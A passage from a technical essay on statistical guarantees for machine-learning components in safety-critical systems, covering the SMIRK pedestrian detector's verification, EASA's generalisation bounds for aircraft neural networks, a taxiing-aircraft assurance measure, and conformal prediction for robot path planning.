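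On its own, the YOLOv5 network failed one requirement, with false positives in 0.21% of images. The autoencoder reduced that to 0.015%, and Borg and colleagues concluded that the detector met every requirement. They compared each observed share with its limit and report no confidence intervals, so every pass is based on a point estimate.

Two of the comparisons have problems that no bound would fix. Borg and colleagues get the detection rate of 94.4% by dividing the number of detections by all 158,066 images in the 80 m category, including 5,880 that don't show a pedestrian. A perfect detector would score only 96.3% this way. Among images with a pedestrian, the rate is 98.0%, so the published figure understates the detector's performance.

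The other error is in SMIRK's favour. The requirement allows at most 1% of five-image sequences to contain two or more misses, but the test report uses a limit of 3%. The observed share is 2.3%, so SMIRK passes the test even though it does not meet the requirement.

Within 80 m, the autoencoder removed 307 false positives but raised the number of misses from 210 to 2,972. That trade may be reasonable, since the driver can make up for a missed pedestrian but not for ghost braking. But either error can kill someone, so the safety argument should include a justification for accepting more of one to reduce the other.

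### Why 10,000 frames may be worth 198

If the images were independent, the 95% bounds would be very close to the scores, because there are so many images. But successive frames of a video show the same person against the same background a tenth of a second apart, so if the detector misses the person in one frame, it will probably miss them in the next.

Statisticians measure this effect as follows. Suppose that each clip has m frames, and let ρ be the correlation between the results for two frames of the same clip. If ρ = 0, the result for one frame says nothing about the others, and if ρ = 1, the whole clip succeeds or fails together. Let σ² be the variance of a single result. The variance of the clip's total is then

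mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ²,

because each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs of frames contributes ρσ². With independent frames it would be only mσ². The ratio of the two is called the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

and dividing the number of frames by it gives the effective sample size. For 10,000 frames from 100 clips of 100 frames each, with ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 50.5 and the effective sample size is about 198. If the detector succeeds on 97% of the frames, the lower bound falls from 96.7% to about 94.1%. A faster camera would hardly help. However many frames it takes of the same 100 clips, the effective sample size never exceeds 200.

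SMIRK's misses cluster. With the autoencoder, it missed 2.0% of the pedestrians within 80 m. If those misses were independent, about 0.37% of five-image sequences would contain two or more. In the test, 2.3% did, which is about six times as many.

Borg and colleagues don't report ρ, but the extreme cases are easy to calculate. The verification images come from 1,888 clips: 616 for each of the three figures, and 40 in which a cube or a pyramid crosses the road. The last column of this table assumes that ρ = 1, so that each clip counts as one test, and keeps the observed proportions. This slightly overcounts the tests, because in some clips the pedestrian never comes within 80 m.

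| Quantity | Limit used in the test | Observed | 95% bound, all frames independent | 95% bound, one test per clip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate within 80 m | at least 93% | 94.4% | 94.3% | 93.4% |
| Miss rate within 50 m | at most 7% | 3.2% | 3.3% | 3.9% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.015% | 0.021% | 0.16% or more |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses | at most 3% | 2.3% | 2.4% | about 3.0% |

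The claims about detections and misses hold even in the last column. The claim about sequences is at the 3% limit, and it fails the written limit of 1% whatever ρ is. The claim about false positives doesn't hold, because even 1,888 tests without a failure would support a limit of only 0.16%. It could hold with a lower ρ.

A larger problem with the false-positive figure is that almost all the images behind it contain a pedestrian, while the hazard is braking when there is no pedestrian. Only the 40 clips with a cube or a pyramid test for that. SMIRK rejected the shape in all 40, but even this perfect result leaves an upper bound of 7.2% on its failure rate.

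All these bounds also treat the clips as random draws from the conditions of use. Borg and colleagues instead laid the routes out on a grid of speeds, angles and distances, which is a sensible way to cover a design domain but doesn't give a random sample. The clips also share the same three pedestrian figures, which are too few to show how often SMIRK would cope with a pedestrian whose appearance is new to it. Even if the detector did well on all three, the lower bound on the share of such pedestrians it can handle would be 37%.

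### The construction worker

As Wiesbrock's railway example showed, an average can hide poor performance on one group. The smaller the group, the less it affects the average. In SMIRK's verification data, 1,031 images show a pedestrian partly outside the picture. With the autoencoder, the detector found the pedestrian in 805 of these images, or 78%. If it had missed all 1,031, the overall detection rate would have fallen by only 0.4 percentage points.

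Borg and colleagues deserve credit for publishing this figure, along with results for men, women, children, runners and other groups. They explain that object detectors are known to have difficulty with partly hidden pedestrians, and they record the weakness in a log of erroneous behaviour. They also call children the most troublesome group and show that the detector meets the requirements for them within the design domain.

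Their counts show a worse problem with the construction worker, the only man in the verification data. The network alone missed him in 54 of 67,609 images, but adding the autoencoder raised that number to 2,600. For the woman, it rose only from 74 to 87. The autoencoder apparently classified the worker as an anomaly, perhaps because nobody in the training images wore work clothes.

All the misses that the autoencoder added were within 50 m of the car. The three figures followed the same routes, so each should appear in about a third of the 87,012 pedestrian images in that range, or roughly 29,000. The 2,546 additional misses of the worker would then give a miss rate of about 9%, which exceeds the 7% limit even though the overall rate is only 3.2%. Borg and colleagues check the limits separately only for children, for whom the miss rate within 50 m is 0.8%.

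A tester who wants to catch such cases can compute a bound for every group, dividing the error allowance among them as in the ranking of robot policies. With g groups, each bound needs confidence 1 − α/g for all of them to hold at once with confidence 1 − α. A claim of 95% success then takes 99 failure-free tests for each of eight groups, instead of 59 for one group. Dividing the allowance adds less testing than covering every group separately, because the number of tests per group grows only with the logarithm of g. The eight groups need 792 tests in all if no test case belongs to two groups.

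The tester also has to choose the groups before seeing the results, because anyone who searches through enough groups afterwards will find one that looks bad by chance. The detector's misses of the worker went from 54 to 2,600 on the same images, which is hard to attribute to chance. But those misses also cluster in clips, and a new test with several figures in work clothes would show whether the clothing is the cause.

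### What AMLAS asks of verification evidence

The 2021 guidance requires at least one verification activity for every safety requirement on the model, using testing, mathematical proof or both. Verification must be sufficiently independent of development, and a log must record how the testers kept their data from the developers. The evidence must also cover the ways conditions can vary, including combinations of these variations, and the engineers must argue that the test platform is representative of the real one.

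The verification stage doesn't require a confidence level, a bound or a minimum number of tests, so SMIRK's point estimates are consistent with the guidance. But Paterson and colleagues describe a performance requirement as a threshold that the model must meet or exceed in operation. The requirement is about true performance, and a test score above the threshold doesn't establish that the model meets it.

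Hawkins and colleagues want AMLAS verification data to test a model "to breaking point", with more of the difficult cases than normal operation would contain. This is a good way to find faults, but the failure rate on such data is not the failure rate in use. Adding a bound to AMLAS would therefore mean asking for a second set of test cases, drawn at random from the operational distribution.

The requirements in the 2025 paper are even harder to bound. Paterson and colleagues combine the conditions on their stop-sign detector into a single requirement, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score summarises how many signs the detector finds, how many of its detections are correct and how accurately it locates them. The exact bound for pass-or-fail tests doesn't apply to this score because it isn't a proportion of successes.

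The detector must also reach 0.90 across a range of rain, fog, glare, light, obstruction and damage to the sign, and the listed levels make 1,728 combinations. Even for a plain success rate of 90%, a simultaneous lower bound for every combination would take 100 failure-free tests of each, or 172,800 in total. In practice, engineers will have to merge combinations and then argue that merging does not hide another case like the construction worker.

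### Confidence arguments

Safety engineers also use the word "confidence" in a sense that has little to do with the 95%. In Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues' *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning for Highly Automated Driving Functions* (2019), a confidence argument accompanies the main safety argument and contains the reasons for believing its evidence. The main argument might be that the detector is good enough because it found 94.4% of pedestrians. The confidence argument must then justify relying on that figure, for example by showing that the labels are correct, the images are realistic and the score measures something relevant to safety.

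AMLAS allows for such arguments. Small black squares in its diagrams mark the points where a claim needs further support, and Hawkins and colleagues place two of them where the argument relies on the data and on the training process.

A confidence level is a number that describes how often a bounding procedure is right if its assumptions hold. A confidence argument gives reasons, usually without a number, for thinking that they do hold. More test images can raise a lower bound at the same confidence level without improving the confidence argument. In SMIRK's simulator, for instance, every pedestrian has the same radar signature, and all the basic shapes share another, simpler one. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that more realistic signatures might have changed the system test results, and running the same simulator for longer would not settle whether they would.

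The two kinds of confidence also differ in whether repeating the test is likely to expose an error. If a 95% bound is wrong through bad luck, a fresh test will probably reveal it, but if the labels are wrong or the simulator is unrealistic, a fresh test of the same kind will repeat the mistake.

### From a missed frame to a missed pedestrian

Missing a pedestrian in one image does not always cause a collision, so Borg and colleagues also tested the whole system in 25 scenarios with a pedestrian, chosen so that every pair of test conditions occurred at least once. SMIRK braked at the first possible moment in all 25. The car still hit the pedestrian in two of them, because the pedestrian had started only 15 or 20 m away. In one of these collisions, the car was travelling at almost its initial speed of 16 m/s. In 13 further scenarios with other objects, SMIRK never braked.

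These tests measure the behavior that the top-level requirement covers, but there are few of them. If the scenarios had been random draws, 25 successes would give a lower bound of 88.7% on the chance of braking for a pedestrian, and the 13 would give 79.4% for ignoring other objects. The construction worker appears in four of the 25 scenarios, too few to rule out a miss rate of 9%. There are far more image tests, but using them requires an explanation of how errors in single images combine to cause a failure to brake.

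They can add up to much less than one might fear. Fränzle, Hagemann and colleagues prove in *Safer Than Perception* (2023) that a car can misjudge a safety-critical condition, such as whether the road ahead is clear, far less often than it misclassifies single objects. A simple case shows how this is possible. Suppose that a car looks at five images and decides by majority whether a pedestrian is there. If the detector misses the pedestrian in each image with probability q, independently of the others, the majority is wrong with probability

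10q³(1 − q)² + 5q⁴(1 − q) + q⁵.

In the images that show pedestrians, SMIRK missed 3.4% of those within 50 m. With q = 0.034, the majority would be wrong about once in 2,700 decisions.

The calculation depends on misses being independent from one image to the next. Suppose one pedestrian in 100 wears something that makes the detector miss them in every image, while the remaining misses are independent and the overall miss rate is still 3.4%. The majority is then wrong slightly more than 1% of the time, nearly 30 times as often as before. Using 50 images instead of five wouldn't bring that rate below 1%. A safety case that relies on repeated images therefore needs evidence of how often errors occur together, which a score for single images doesn't provide.

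A second sensor that fails for different reasons can help, but the effect depends on how the system combines the two. If the car brakes only when both sensors report a pedestrian, and their errors are independent, the probability of a false alarm is the product of the sensors' false-alarm probabilities, and the probability of a miss is nearly the sum of their miss probabilities. If either sensor alone can trigger the brakes, the probability of a miss is the product and the probability of a false alarm is nearly the sum. SMIRK brakes only when its radar, detector, autoencoder and rules all agree, so each added check makes ghost braking less likely and missed pedestrians more likely.

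Once the autoencoder has rejected an object, SMIRK treats it as an anomaly in all later images, so the object can't trigger the brakes. This rule protects against ghost braking, but if the autoencoder rejects a pedestrian in the first image that SMIRK checks, the car will not brake for that person. Checking later images therefore can't reduce the rate of wrongful rejection over the whole encounter below the rate in that first image.

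## A neural network that guides aircraft landings: bounds from learning theory

SMIRK's makers reported its error rates without bounds. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wants more than that from a neural network in an aircraft. Between 2019 and 2021, EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company that builds autonomous flight control software, worked out what a suitable guarantee might look like. Their two joint reports are both called *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks*. The first, from March 2020, studies a Daedalean system that guides landings, and the second, on work that ended in May 2021, studies one that spots other aircraft.

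EASA describes the landing system as being for light aircraft in daylight and good visibility, with a forward-looking camera as its only external sensor. The system finds runways in the camera images, and the pilot selects one. During the final descent, it reports the aircraft's position relative to the runway and its deviation from the planned glide path, much as a radio-based instrument landing system does. The neural network processes each image separately, and conventional tracking software combines the results over time.

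### A bound on the gap between measured and true error

Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, the current edition of the second report, give the form of the guarantee. Let q(h) be the average error of a network h on images drawn from the operational distribution, and let q̂(h) be its average error on n images during development. The guarantee is that q(h) is less than q̂(h) + ε, where the margin ε shrinks towards zero as n grows. Their formula leaves out the confidence level. Some draws of images are unlucky, so the full statement has to be

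P(q(h) ≤ q̂(h) + ε) ≥ 1 − α.

The error can be any score between 0 and 1, such as the share of images in which the network puts the runway in the wrong place. Then q(h) is the failure probability per image, and q̂(h) + ε is an upper confidence bound on it.

Learning theorists call q(h) − q̂(h) the generalisation gap. Hoeffding's inequality bounds it if the network was fixed before the n images were drawn. The inequality doesn't apply to the training images, because the network was chosen for doing well on them. A network that had memorised them would have a measured error of zero and might still fail on every new runway. Theorists can instead bound the gap for every network that training could have produced, weight those networks in advance, or keep some images out of training and test the network on those.

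### Model capacity

Suppose that training can produce only one of M networks, and that someone could list all M before collecting the images. For any single network on the list, the chance that its measured error is too low by more than ε is at most exp(−2nε²). The chance that this happens to at least one of them is at most M times as large. Setting M · exp(−2nε²) equal to α gives

ε = √((ln M + ln(1/α)) / (2n)).

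This margin holds for all M networks at once, so it holds for whichever one training selects, even if training uses the same n images.

Computers store weights in a finite number of bits, so M is finite for any real network, but it is enormous. Two million weights of 32 bits each can take 2^64,000,000 different settings, so ln M is about 44 million. With 10,000 images and 95% confidence, the margin is 47. Theorists call such a bound vacuous, because an error rate can never exceed 1 and the bound therefore adds no information. Reducing the margin to 0.05 would take about nine billion images.

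Counting bits is crude, because many settings of the weights make the network behave in the same way. The Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension, or VC dimension, measures what a family of yes-or-no classifiers can do. It is the largest number d of inputs that the family can label in every possible way. Straight lines that separate "yes" from "no" in a plane can do this for three points but not for any four, so their VC dimension is 3. A family can fit even coin-flip labels on some set of d inputs, which is why a perfect score on so few inputs is no evidence of learning. For n greater than d, a classical form of the margin is

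ε = √((d · (ln(2n/d) + 1) + ln(4/α)) / n).

For straight lines and 10,000 points, the formula gives a reasonably small margin of 0.058. For deep networks, d is usually at least as large as the number of weights. If d is two million, 10,000 images are too few for the formula to apply, and a margin of 0.05 would require about eight billion images.

So the more refined measure hardly helps. Both formulas have to hold for the worst network in the family, including one that has memorised its training data. Training on real images may rarely produce such a network, but a capacity bound does not depend on how likely each network is.

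### PAC-Bayes

PAC-Bayes bounds do take account of it. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) Before seeing the data, the developer chooses a prior P, a probability distribution over all possible networks. After training, the developer describes the result by a second distribution, Q, which typically puts most of its weight on networks close to the trained one. A standard version of the bound states that, with probability at least 1 − α, the average true error under Q exceeds the average measured error by at most

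√((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/α)) / (2n)).

KL(Q‖P) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero if Q equals P and grows as Q moves weight to networks that have low probability under P. It replaces ln M, so the penalty depends on how improbable the trained network is under the prior rather than on how many networks there are.

With 10,000 images at 95% confidence, a divergence of 1,000 gives a margin of 0.22. A margin of 0.05 requires a divergence of at most about 42. If Q is concentrated on a set of good networks, the divergence is at least ln(1/P(set)), so a margin of 0.05 requires the prior to give that set a probability of at least about one in 10^18. Even this small probability can be hard to reach. Suppose a network is good only if each of its two million weights has the right sign, and the prior treats both signs as equally likely. The good networks then have a prior probability of 2^−2,000,000,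 and the margin is above 8.

Picard-Weibel and colleagues examine this condition in general in *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?* (2025). They find that the best guarantee a PAC-Bayes bound can give depends only on how the true error is distributed under the prior. The bound can guarantee a low target error only if the prior already gives enough weight to networks that perform well. In deep learning, researchers therefore often use data to choose the prior. They train a network on some of the images, centre the prior on it, and compute the bound from the remaining images.

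That procedure is valid, but it undermines the claim that PAC-Bayes explains why networks generalise, because the network at the centre of the prior already generalised before the bound was applied. This need not concern an aviation authority, since a certificate has to be correct but doesn't have to explain anything, though the authority should ask what the method gains. If training stops at the prior, the divergence is zero and the margin for 10,000 remaining images is 0.020, which is looser than an ordinary test on the same images would give. The method helps only if the developers also train on those remaining images, and if this reduces the network's error by more than the added divergence widens the margin.

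The bound applies to an average over Q, as if the system picked a network at random for each image. An airline would want to install one fixed network, and extending the bound to that network takes another step in the argument.

### A held-out test set

If the developers freeze the network before anyone draws the test images, Hoeffding's inequality applies directly. For 10,000 images at 95% confidence, the margin is √(ln 20 / 20,000), or about 0.012, regardless of the network's size. When each image is simply right or wrong, the exact binomial bound is tighter. With 100 errors in 10,000 images, it gives an upper limit of 1.2% on the true error rate, compared with 2.2% from Hoeffding's inequality.

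As with SMIRK's clips, successive video images are not independent tests. If the 10,000 images come from ten landing approaches and the network's error is the same throughout each approach, the margin is 0.39.

The bound also holds only for the version of the network that was tested, but developers usually compress or convert a network after training so that it runs on aircraft hardware. Cima and colleagues call it a fundamental requirement that the performance guarantee still hold after this step. The most direct evidence that it does is a test of the compressed or converted network on the hardware the aircraft will use.

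Developers also rarely train just one network. Suppose they train 100 and keep the one with the lowest error on the test set. If all 100 have a true error of 5% and their scores vary independently, the winner will score about 4.5%, even though it is no better than the rest. Setting M = 100 in the formula accounts for this by widening the margin from 0.012 to about 0.020, which is enough whether or not the scores are correlated. Because the margin depends on the logarithm of M, choosing the best of a million networks would widen it only to 0.029.

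But this holds only if the developers specified all the candidates before they saw any test results. More often they look at a score, change something and test again. If each result determines which of two possible versions comes next, 100 rounds can lead to any of 2^100 networks, and the margin is 0.060. This margin also assumes the team learned only a yes or a no from each test. If someone studies the failed images and designs the next version around them, they have used the test set for training, and the margin can't be calculated by simply counting networks.

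| Route, with 10,000 images and 95% confidence | Margin |
|---|---|
| Counting all networks with two million 32-bit weights | 47 |
| PAC-Bayes, divergence of 1,000 | 0.22 |
| Test set, 100 rounds of test and change | 0.060 |
| Test set, best of 100 networks specified beforehand | 0.020 |
| Test set, one network | 0.012 |

The usual remedy is to choose among networks using a separate validation set and to use the test set only once, at the end. Cima and colleagues call the 2020 report's wording on this point somewhat misleading and correct it. In their process, developers repeat training and validation without using the test set. Cima and colleagues allow developers to test several models on it, but only under careful control, because such tests could otherwise invalidate the guarantee.

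### From one image to a flight

An error margin of 0.012 per image is very far from the one in a billion per flight hour that aviation rules allow for catastrophic failures. The safety argument therefore depends heavily on what happens between the image and the aircraft. In the failure analysis for the traffic detection system, for example, Cima and colleagues classify a failure as minor if the system stops working and warns the crew, because the pilots then know that they have to watch for traffic themselves. They classify a failure without a warning as major, or as hazardous if another aircraft then poses a threat. The safety argument needs the probability of a failure without a warning while another aircraft is near, which an average error per image doesn't provide.

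The tracking software is supposed to keep small error rates from accumulating over a flight. The public edition omits the sections on how Daedalean integrated the tracking, for confidentiality, but a calculation with invented figures illustrates how much tracking could reduce failures. Suppose the network misses a visible aircraft in 1% of images and the camera takes ten images a second. That makes 360 misses per hour with traffic in view. Suppose also that the tracking software can bridge gaps of up to four images, so the system fails only after five misses in a row. If misses are independent, this happens about once in 280,000 hours.

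Now suppose that each miss has a 50% chance of being followed by another. The network still misses 1% of images, and its per-image bound is unchanged, but runs of five or more misses now start about 11 times an hour.

Cima and colleagues give reasons to expect both isolated errors and sequences of errors. A network may fail on one image because of a quirk that vanishes when a single pixel changes, in which case it is no more likely to fail on the next image than on any other. Or the aircraft may have entered conditions that were rare in the training data or are inherently hard, in which case errors come in sequences. They conclude that developers have to measure errors separately under different operating conditions, because the guarantee covers only the average.

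Errors in one direction cause a related problem in landing guidance. If software averages 100 position estimates with independent errors of typically 3 m, the error of the average is about 0.3 m. If the network always places the runway 3 m too far to the left, the average is also off by 3 m. A bound on the size of the error can't distinguish the two cases. The mathematics behind many tracking filters, such as the Kalman filter, assumes that errors average out to zero and are uncorrelated over time, so the developers have to test those assumptions separately.

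All of this assumes that the images in flight come from the same distribution as the test images. Cima and colleagues show that a network trained to detect aircraft identified a traffic cone as a helicopter, a failure that probably no test set of aircraft images would have predicted. The network's training images included a helicopter type whose rotor sits on a part shaped somewhat like a cone.

They therefore want a monitor that compares incoming images with the expected conditions. It can check simple quantities such as altitude, time of day, brightness and contrast. If these have the wrong distribution, so do the images, but the converse doesn't hold, because a colour image of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 values and can be strange in ways that brightness and contrast don't reveal. The chance that an unfamiliar image gets past the monitor has to enter the calculation. In the worst case,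 where every such image causes an error,

failure probability per image ≤ q̂(h) + ε + P(image is unfamiliar and the monitor misses it).

If 2% of images in service are unfamiliar and the monitor misses 10% of them, the last term is 0.002. Testing on more images from the familiar distribution will not reduce it.

### What EASA asks for

EASA has called the generalisation guarantee "a crucial characteristic" of learning assurance, its name for the process by which developers show that a trained model will behave as intended. Its concept paper on machine learning (Issue 2, 2024), which it describes as usable but not yet definitive guidance, sets out objectives for systems that assist people or work in a team with them. EASA was counting on three sources for the means of meeting these objectives: experience from certification projects, a research project called MLEAP, and an industry standard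 (ARP6983/ED-324) that a joint working group of the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE was preparing.

EASA asked the MLEAP researchers, among other things, for methods to quantify generalisation guarantees. They tried several bounds from learning theory, first on small examples and then on three aviation tasks: transcribing air traffic control radio, detecting damage on aircraft, and avoiding collisions between drones. Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues report in *MLEAP* (2024) that the bounds were precise for moderately sized networks but inconclusive for deep ones, as the arithmetic above suggests. Some measures based on the size of a network's weights correlated negatively with generalisation, so a developer who relied on them could choose a worse network.

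Galibert and colleagues recommend supplementing the bounds with statistical hypothesis tests, simulation and analysis of the remaining errors. They also ask what the damage detector's target accuracy of 95% means for an aircraft if the distribution of the other 5% of cases is unknown.

Some learned models need no generalisation bound for part of their task. In the collision avoidance task, the network has to reproduce existing lookup tables. Because the tables are finite, developers can in principle compare the network's output with every entry, which leaves no sampling error. This comparison would not show how the network behaves between entries or whether the tables themselves are right.

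EASA plans to turn its guidance into formal rules through rulemaking task RMT.0742. The first step is a general framework for trustworthy AI, and the second adapts the rules of individual domains such as air traffic management. Until such rules exist, EASA can apply the concept paper's objectives to a single project through a document called a certification review item. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, 2026) reports that there are still no regulatory guidelines on which tools and methods developers should use to meet the objectives. An applicant who uses a generalisation bound therefore has to justify the choice of bound as well as its value. A bound computed from a large, independent test set that the developers have used only once seems the easiest to defend.

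### A taxiing aircraft and its centreline

A network can be accurate while the aircraft is in the wrong place, so Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020) measured a property of the aircraft in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*. They studied an unmanned aircraft that taxis along a runway by itself. A network with about 100 layers and more than two million weights uses images from a camera on the wing to estimate the nose wheel's distance from the centreline and the direction the aircraft is pointing. A conventional controller then steers the aircraft.

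Experienced pilots had helped to set the limit at 2 m on either side of the centreline. If the aircraft is 3 m off and the network correctly estimates 3 m, the network's error is zero and the aircraft has still broken the limit. If the aircraft is on the centreline and the network is wrong by 1 m, there may be no harm at all. Asaadi and colleagues therefore compute an "assurance measure",

Pr(|true distance from the centreline| < 2 m).

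The assurance measure comes from a dynamic Bayesian network, a probability model that is updated as the aircraft moves. The model divides the possible distances into nine intervals. At each step it combines the previous position, the neural network's previous estimates (on which the controller acted), the current camera image and a check for abnormal images. The assurance measure is the sum of the probabilities of the seven intervals within 2 m. The model can also forecast the position over six steps of a third of a second each, without new observations.

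In one simulated scenario the assurance measure was about 95%. This is a Bayesian probability for one aircraft at one moment, given its latest sensor readings, unlike the confidence level of a generalisation bound, and it depends on the model being right. An operator can use the measure during the run to slow or stop the aircraft, which is impossible with a fixed bound on average error. The probability that the aircraft stays within 2 m for the whole run may be much lower.

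Asaadi and colleagues withdraw the claim of safe taxiing when the model gives at least a 30% probability that the aircraft is off by 2 m or more. They and their industrial partners chose this threshold by engineering judgement, so that the aircraft would not stop too often. The claim can therefore stand when that probability is 29%. Few people would call such a claim a guarantee, although the runway is wider than the 2 m limit, so the risk of leaving the runway need not be 29%.

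The probability model was most useful when conditions changed. One version of the neural network was trained only on images from clear days. In a simulated test under an overcast sky at 12:15 pm, its estimates revealed only 1% of the cases in which the aircraft was outside the limit, while the probability model detected 99%. However, the probability model recognised only 80% of the cases in which the aircraft was within the limit, compared with 100% for the neural network, so it would order some unnecessary stops in service.

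These percentages are simulation-based point estimates of how well the model separates safe positions from unsafe ones at the 30% threshold. They don't measure whether its probabilities are calibrated, for example whether the aircraft is within 2 m in 95% of the cases where the model gives a probability of 95%. To check that, a tester would have to collect such cases from many independent runs and put a lower confidence bound on the share in which the aircraft was within 2 m.

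## A robot that plans around pedestrians: guarantees that hold only on average

A robot that drives among pedestrians has to plan around where they will be in the next few seconds, and some of its forecasts will be wrong. *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2022) uses the forecaster's past errors to set a safety margin. If 95% of past forecasts were within 40 cm of the person's actual position, the robot stays 40 cm further from each forecast position than it otherwise would. The forecaster can be any program, including a neural network that nobody can analyse, and the engineers don't need a model of how people walk.

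In the earlier cases, testers took a model as given and measured how often it failed. Here the engineers choose an acceptable failure rate first, and the data determine how large the margin has to be. The guarantee is weaker than it looks, because it averages over all the data sets the engineers might have collected.

### From past errors to a margin

The method is called split conformal prediction. Let ε be the share of misses that the engineers will tolerate, for example 5%.

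1. Split the recorded trajectories into a training set and a calibration set of n trajectories.
2. Train the forecaster on the training set and freeze it.
3. Run it on every calibration trajectory and record the error, which is the distance between the forecast position and the real one.
4. Sort the n errors from smallest to largest and use the k-th as the margin, where k is (n + 1)(1 − ε) rounded up.

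If k is larger than n, the calibration set is too small and the method gives no finite margin. Otherwise the guarantee is

P(next error ≤ margin) ≥ 1 − ε.

The proof uses only the ranks of the errors. With 99 calibration trajectories and ε = 5%, k is 95. Sorting the next error together with the 99 old ones puts it in one of 100 places. If each place is equally likely, the next error has a 95% chance of being among the 95 smallest, in which case it is within the margin.

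The assumption behind "equally likely" is exchangeability, which means that reordering the data would not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are always exchangeable, and so are cards dealt from a shuffled deck, even though the cards are not independent. Successive positions of one pedestrian are not exchangeable, so Lindemann and colleagues count a whole trajectory as one data point. If engineers calibrate on weekday mornings and the robot works on Saturday nights, the next error is not exchangeable with the calibration errors, and the proof fails.

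### Planning with the margin

At every step, the robot observes where everyone is, forecasts their paths, computes the best route that stays outside the margins, and carries out only the first move before replanning. If the robot is at least d plus the margin from a forecast position, and the person is within the margin of that position, then the robot is at least d from the person.

A trip has T steps, and a miss at any of them could lead to a collision, so Lindemann and colleagues divide ε by T. For 20 steps and ε = 5%, each margin has to hold with probability 99.75%. With 2,000 calibration trajectories, each margin is then the fifth-largest error at that step. The theorem also requires the planner to find a permitted route at every step. In a dense crowd there may not be one, and the theorem doesn't cover what the robot does then.

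In the first experiment, three simulated pedestrians walked for 20 steps, or 2.5 seconds. In 498 of 500 test trajectories, all three stayed within the margins around the forecasts made at the start. That is 99.6% against a target of 95%, so dividing ε by T made the margins quite conservative. Replanning lowered the average penalty for a route, which was larger at high speeds, from 414 to 367, because forecasts for the next step are more accurate and need smaller margins.

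The second experiment used the driving simulator CARLA. A car crossed an intersection with four pedestrians in runs of 30 seconds, or 60 planning steps, and came too close to someone in one of 100 runs. The car did not quite follow the method covered by Lindemann and colleagues' theorem, although they take the result as confirmation of it. They had only 1,500 calibration trajectories, so they divided ε by 30 instead of 60, which alone lowers the guaranteed rate from 95% to 90%. For each forecast distance, they also used the smallest of the margins computed at different times, and they let the planner reduce a margin when it would otherwise have had no solution.

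The result is still useful as an ordinary test of that car at that simulated intersection. Using the exact bound, one failure in 100 independent runs supports a failure rate of at most 5% at 95% confidence, and this requires no theorem about forecasts.

### What the 95% averages over

The probability in the conformal guarantee covers two random draws, the calibration set and the next trajectory. But a manufacturer draws one calibration set and installs the resulting margin in every car. If that set contains unusually few bad forecasts, the margin is too small for the whole fleet on every trip. Blain, Thirion and Neuvial (2025) make a related point in *False Coverage Proportion Control for Conformal Prediction*. When one calibration set is used for many cases, the share of misses is right on average but can vary widely around that average.

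The size of this effect is known exactly. Call the share of future errors within a given margin its coverage, p. If the errors have a continuous distribution, replacing each one by the share of all possible errors below it turns the calibration errors into n random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. The coverage of the margin is the k-th smallest of these numbers. As *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) derives, it follows the distribution

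p ~ Beta(k, n − k + 1).

For 99 trajectories and a 95% target, coverage follows a Beta(95, 5) distribution, whose mean is exactly 95%. Coverage is below 95% whenever four or fewer of the 99 errors are among the largest 5% of all possible errors, which happens with a probability of about 44% by the binomial formula. In 5% of calibrations, coverage is below 91%.

| Calibration trajectories | Rank of the error used | Calibrations with coverage below 95% | Fifth percentile of coverage |
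|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 19th | 38% | 85.4% |
| 59 | 57th | 43% | 89.7% |
| 99 | 95th | 44% | 91.0% |
| 999 | 950th | 48% | 93.8% |

Average coverage is exactly 95% in every row. A larger calibration set makes shortfalls in coverage smaller but not less likely. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) questions the clinical relevance of the average guarantee because it holds however small the calibration set is, and an unlucky set can still lead to poor coverage. Engineers can use the Beta distribution to decide how much data to collect, as *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* (2024) does for a robot planner.

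### A guarantee for the calibration set in hand

Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, formulated a stronger guarantee with two probabilities:

P(p ≥ 1 − ε) ≥ 1 − α,

where the outer probability refers to the draw of the calibration set. This makes 1 − ε a lower confidence bound on the coverage of the margin actually installed. To get it, the engineers use a larger error as the margin. They choose the smallest rank k for which

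Σ C(n, i) · εⁱ · (1 − ε)^(n − i) ≤ α, with i running from 0 to n − k.

The sum is the probability that the margin is too small, which happens when at most n − k of the errors come from the worst ε of all possible errors. With 99 trajectories, ε = 5% and α = 5%, the rank rises from 95 to 98. The margin is then the second-largest error, and it falls short of 95% coverage in 3.9% of calibrations. This margin covers 98% of cases on average, so the robot takes wider detours than 95% coverage requires. With 999 trajectories, the rank is 961 and average coverage is 96.1%, so the stronger guarantee needs less extra margin when there is more data.

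At least 59 trajectories are necessary, the same number as for claiming 95% success from trials without a failure, because the formula is the same. *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (Vincent, Feldman and Schwager, 2023), a separate paper from the ice-pouring study, uses the rule to bound the cost that a robot exceeds only rarely, and traces the rule to statistical work from 1945.

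Lindemann and colleagues prove only the average guarantee. In their first experiment, the stronger guarantee would have to hold for 20 margins at once, so each could have an α of at most 0.25%. Even a margin set to the largest of 2,000 errors has a 0.7% chance of covering less than the required 99.75%. That chance is too high, and they would have needed 2,394 calibration trajectories to lower it enough. Some newer work on control builds in the stronger guarantee. For example, *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (2026) does so when calibrating predictions of the states a system can reach.

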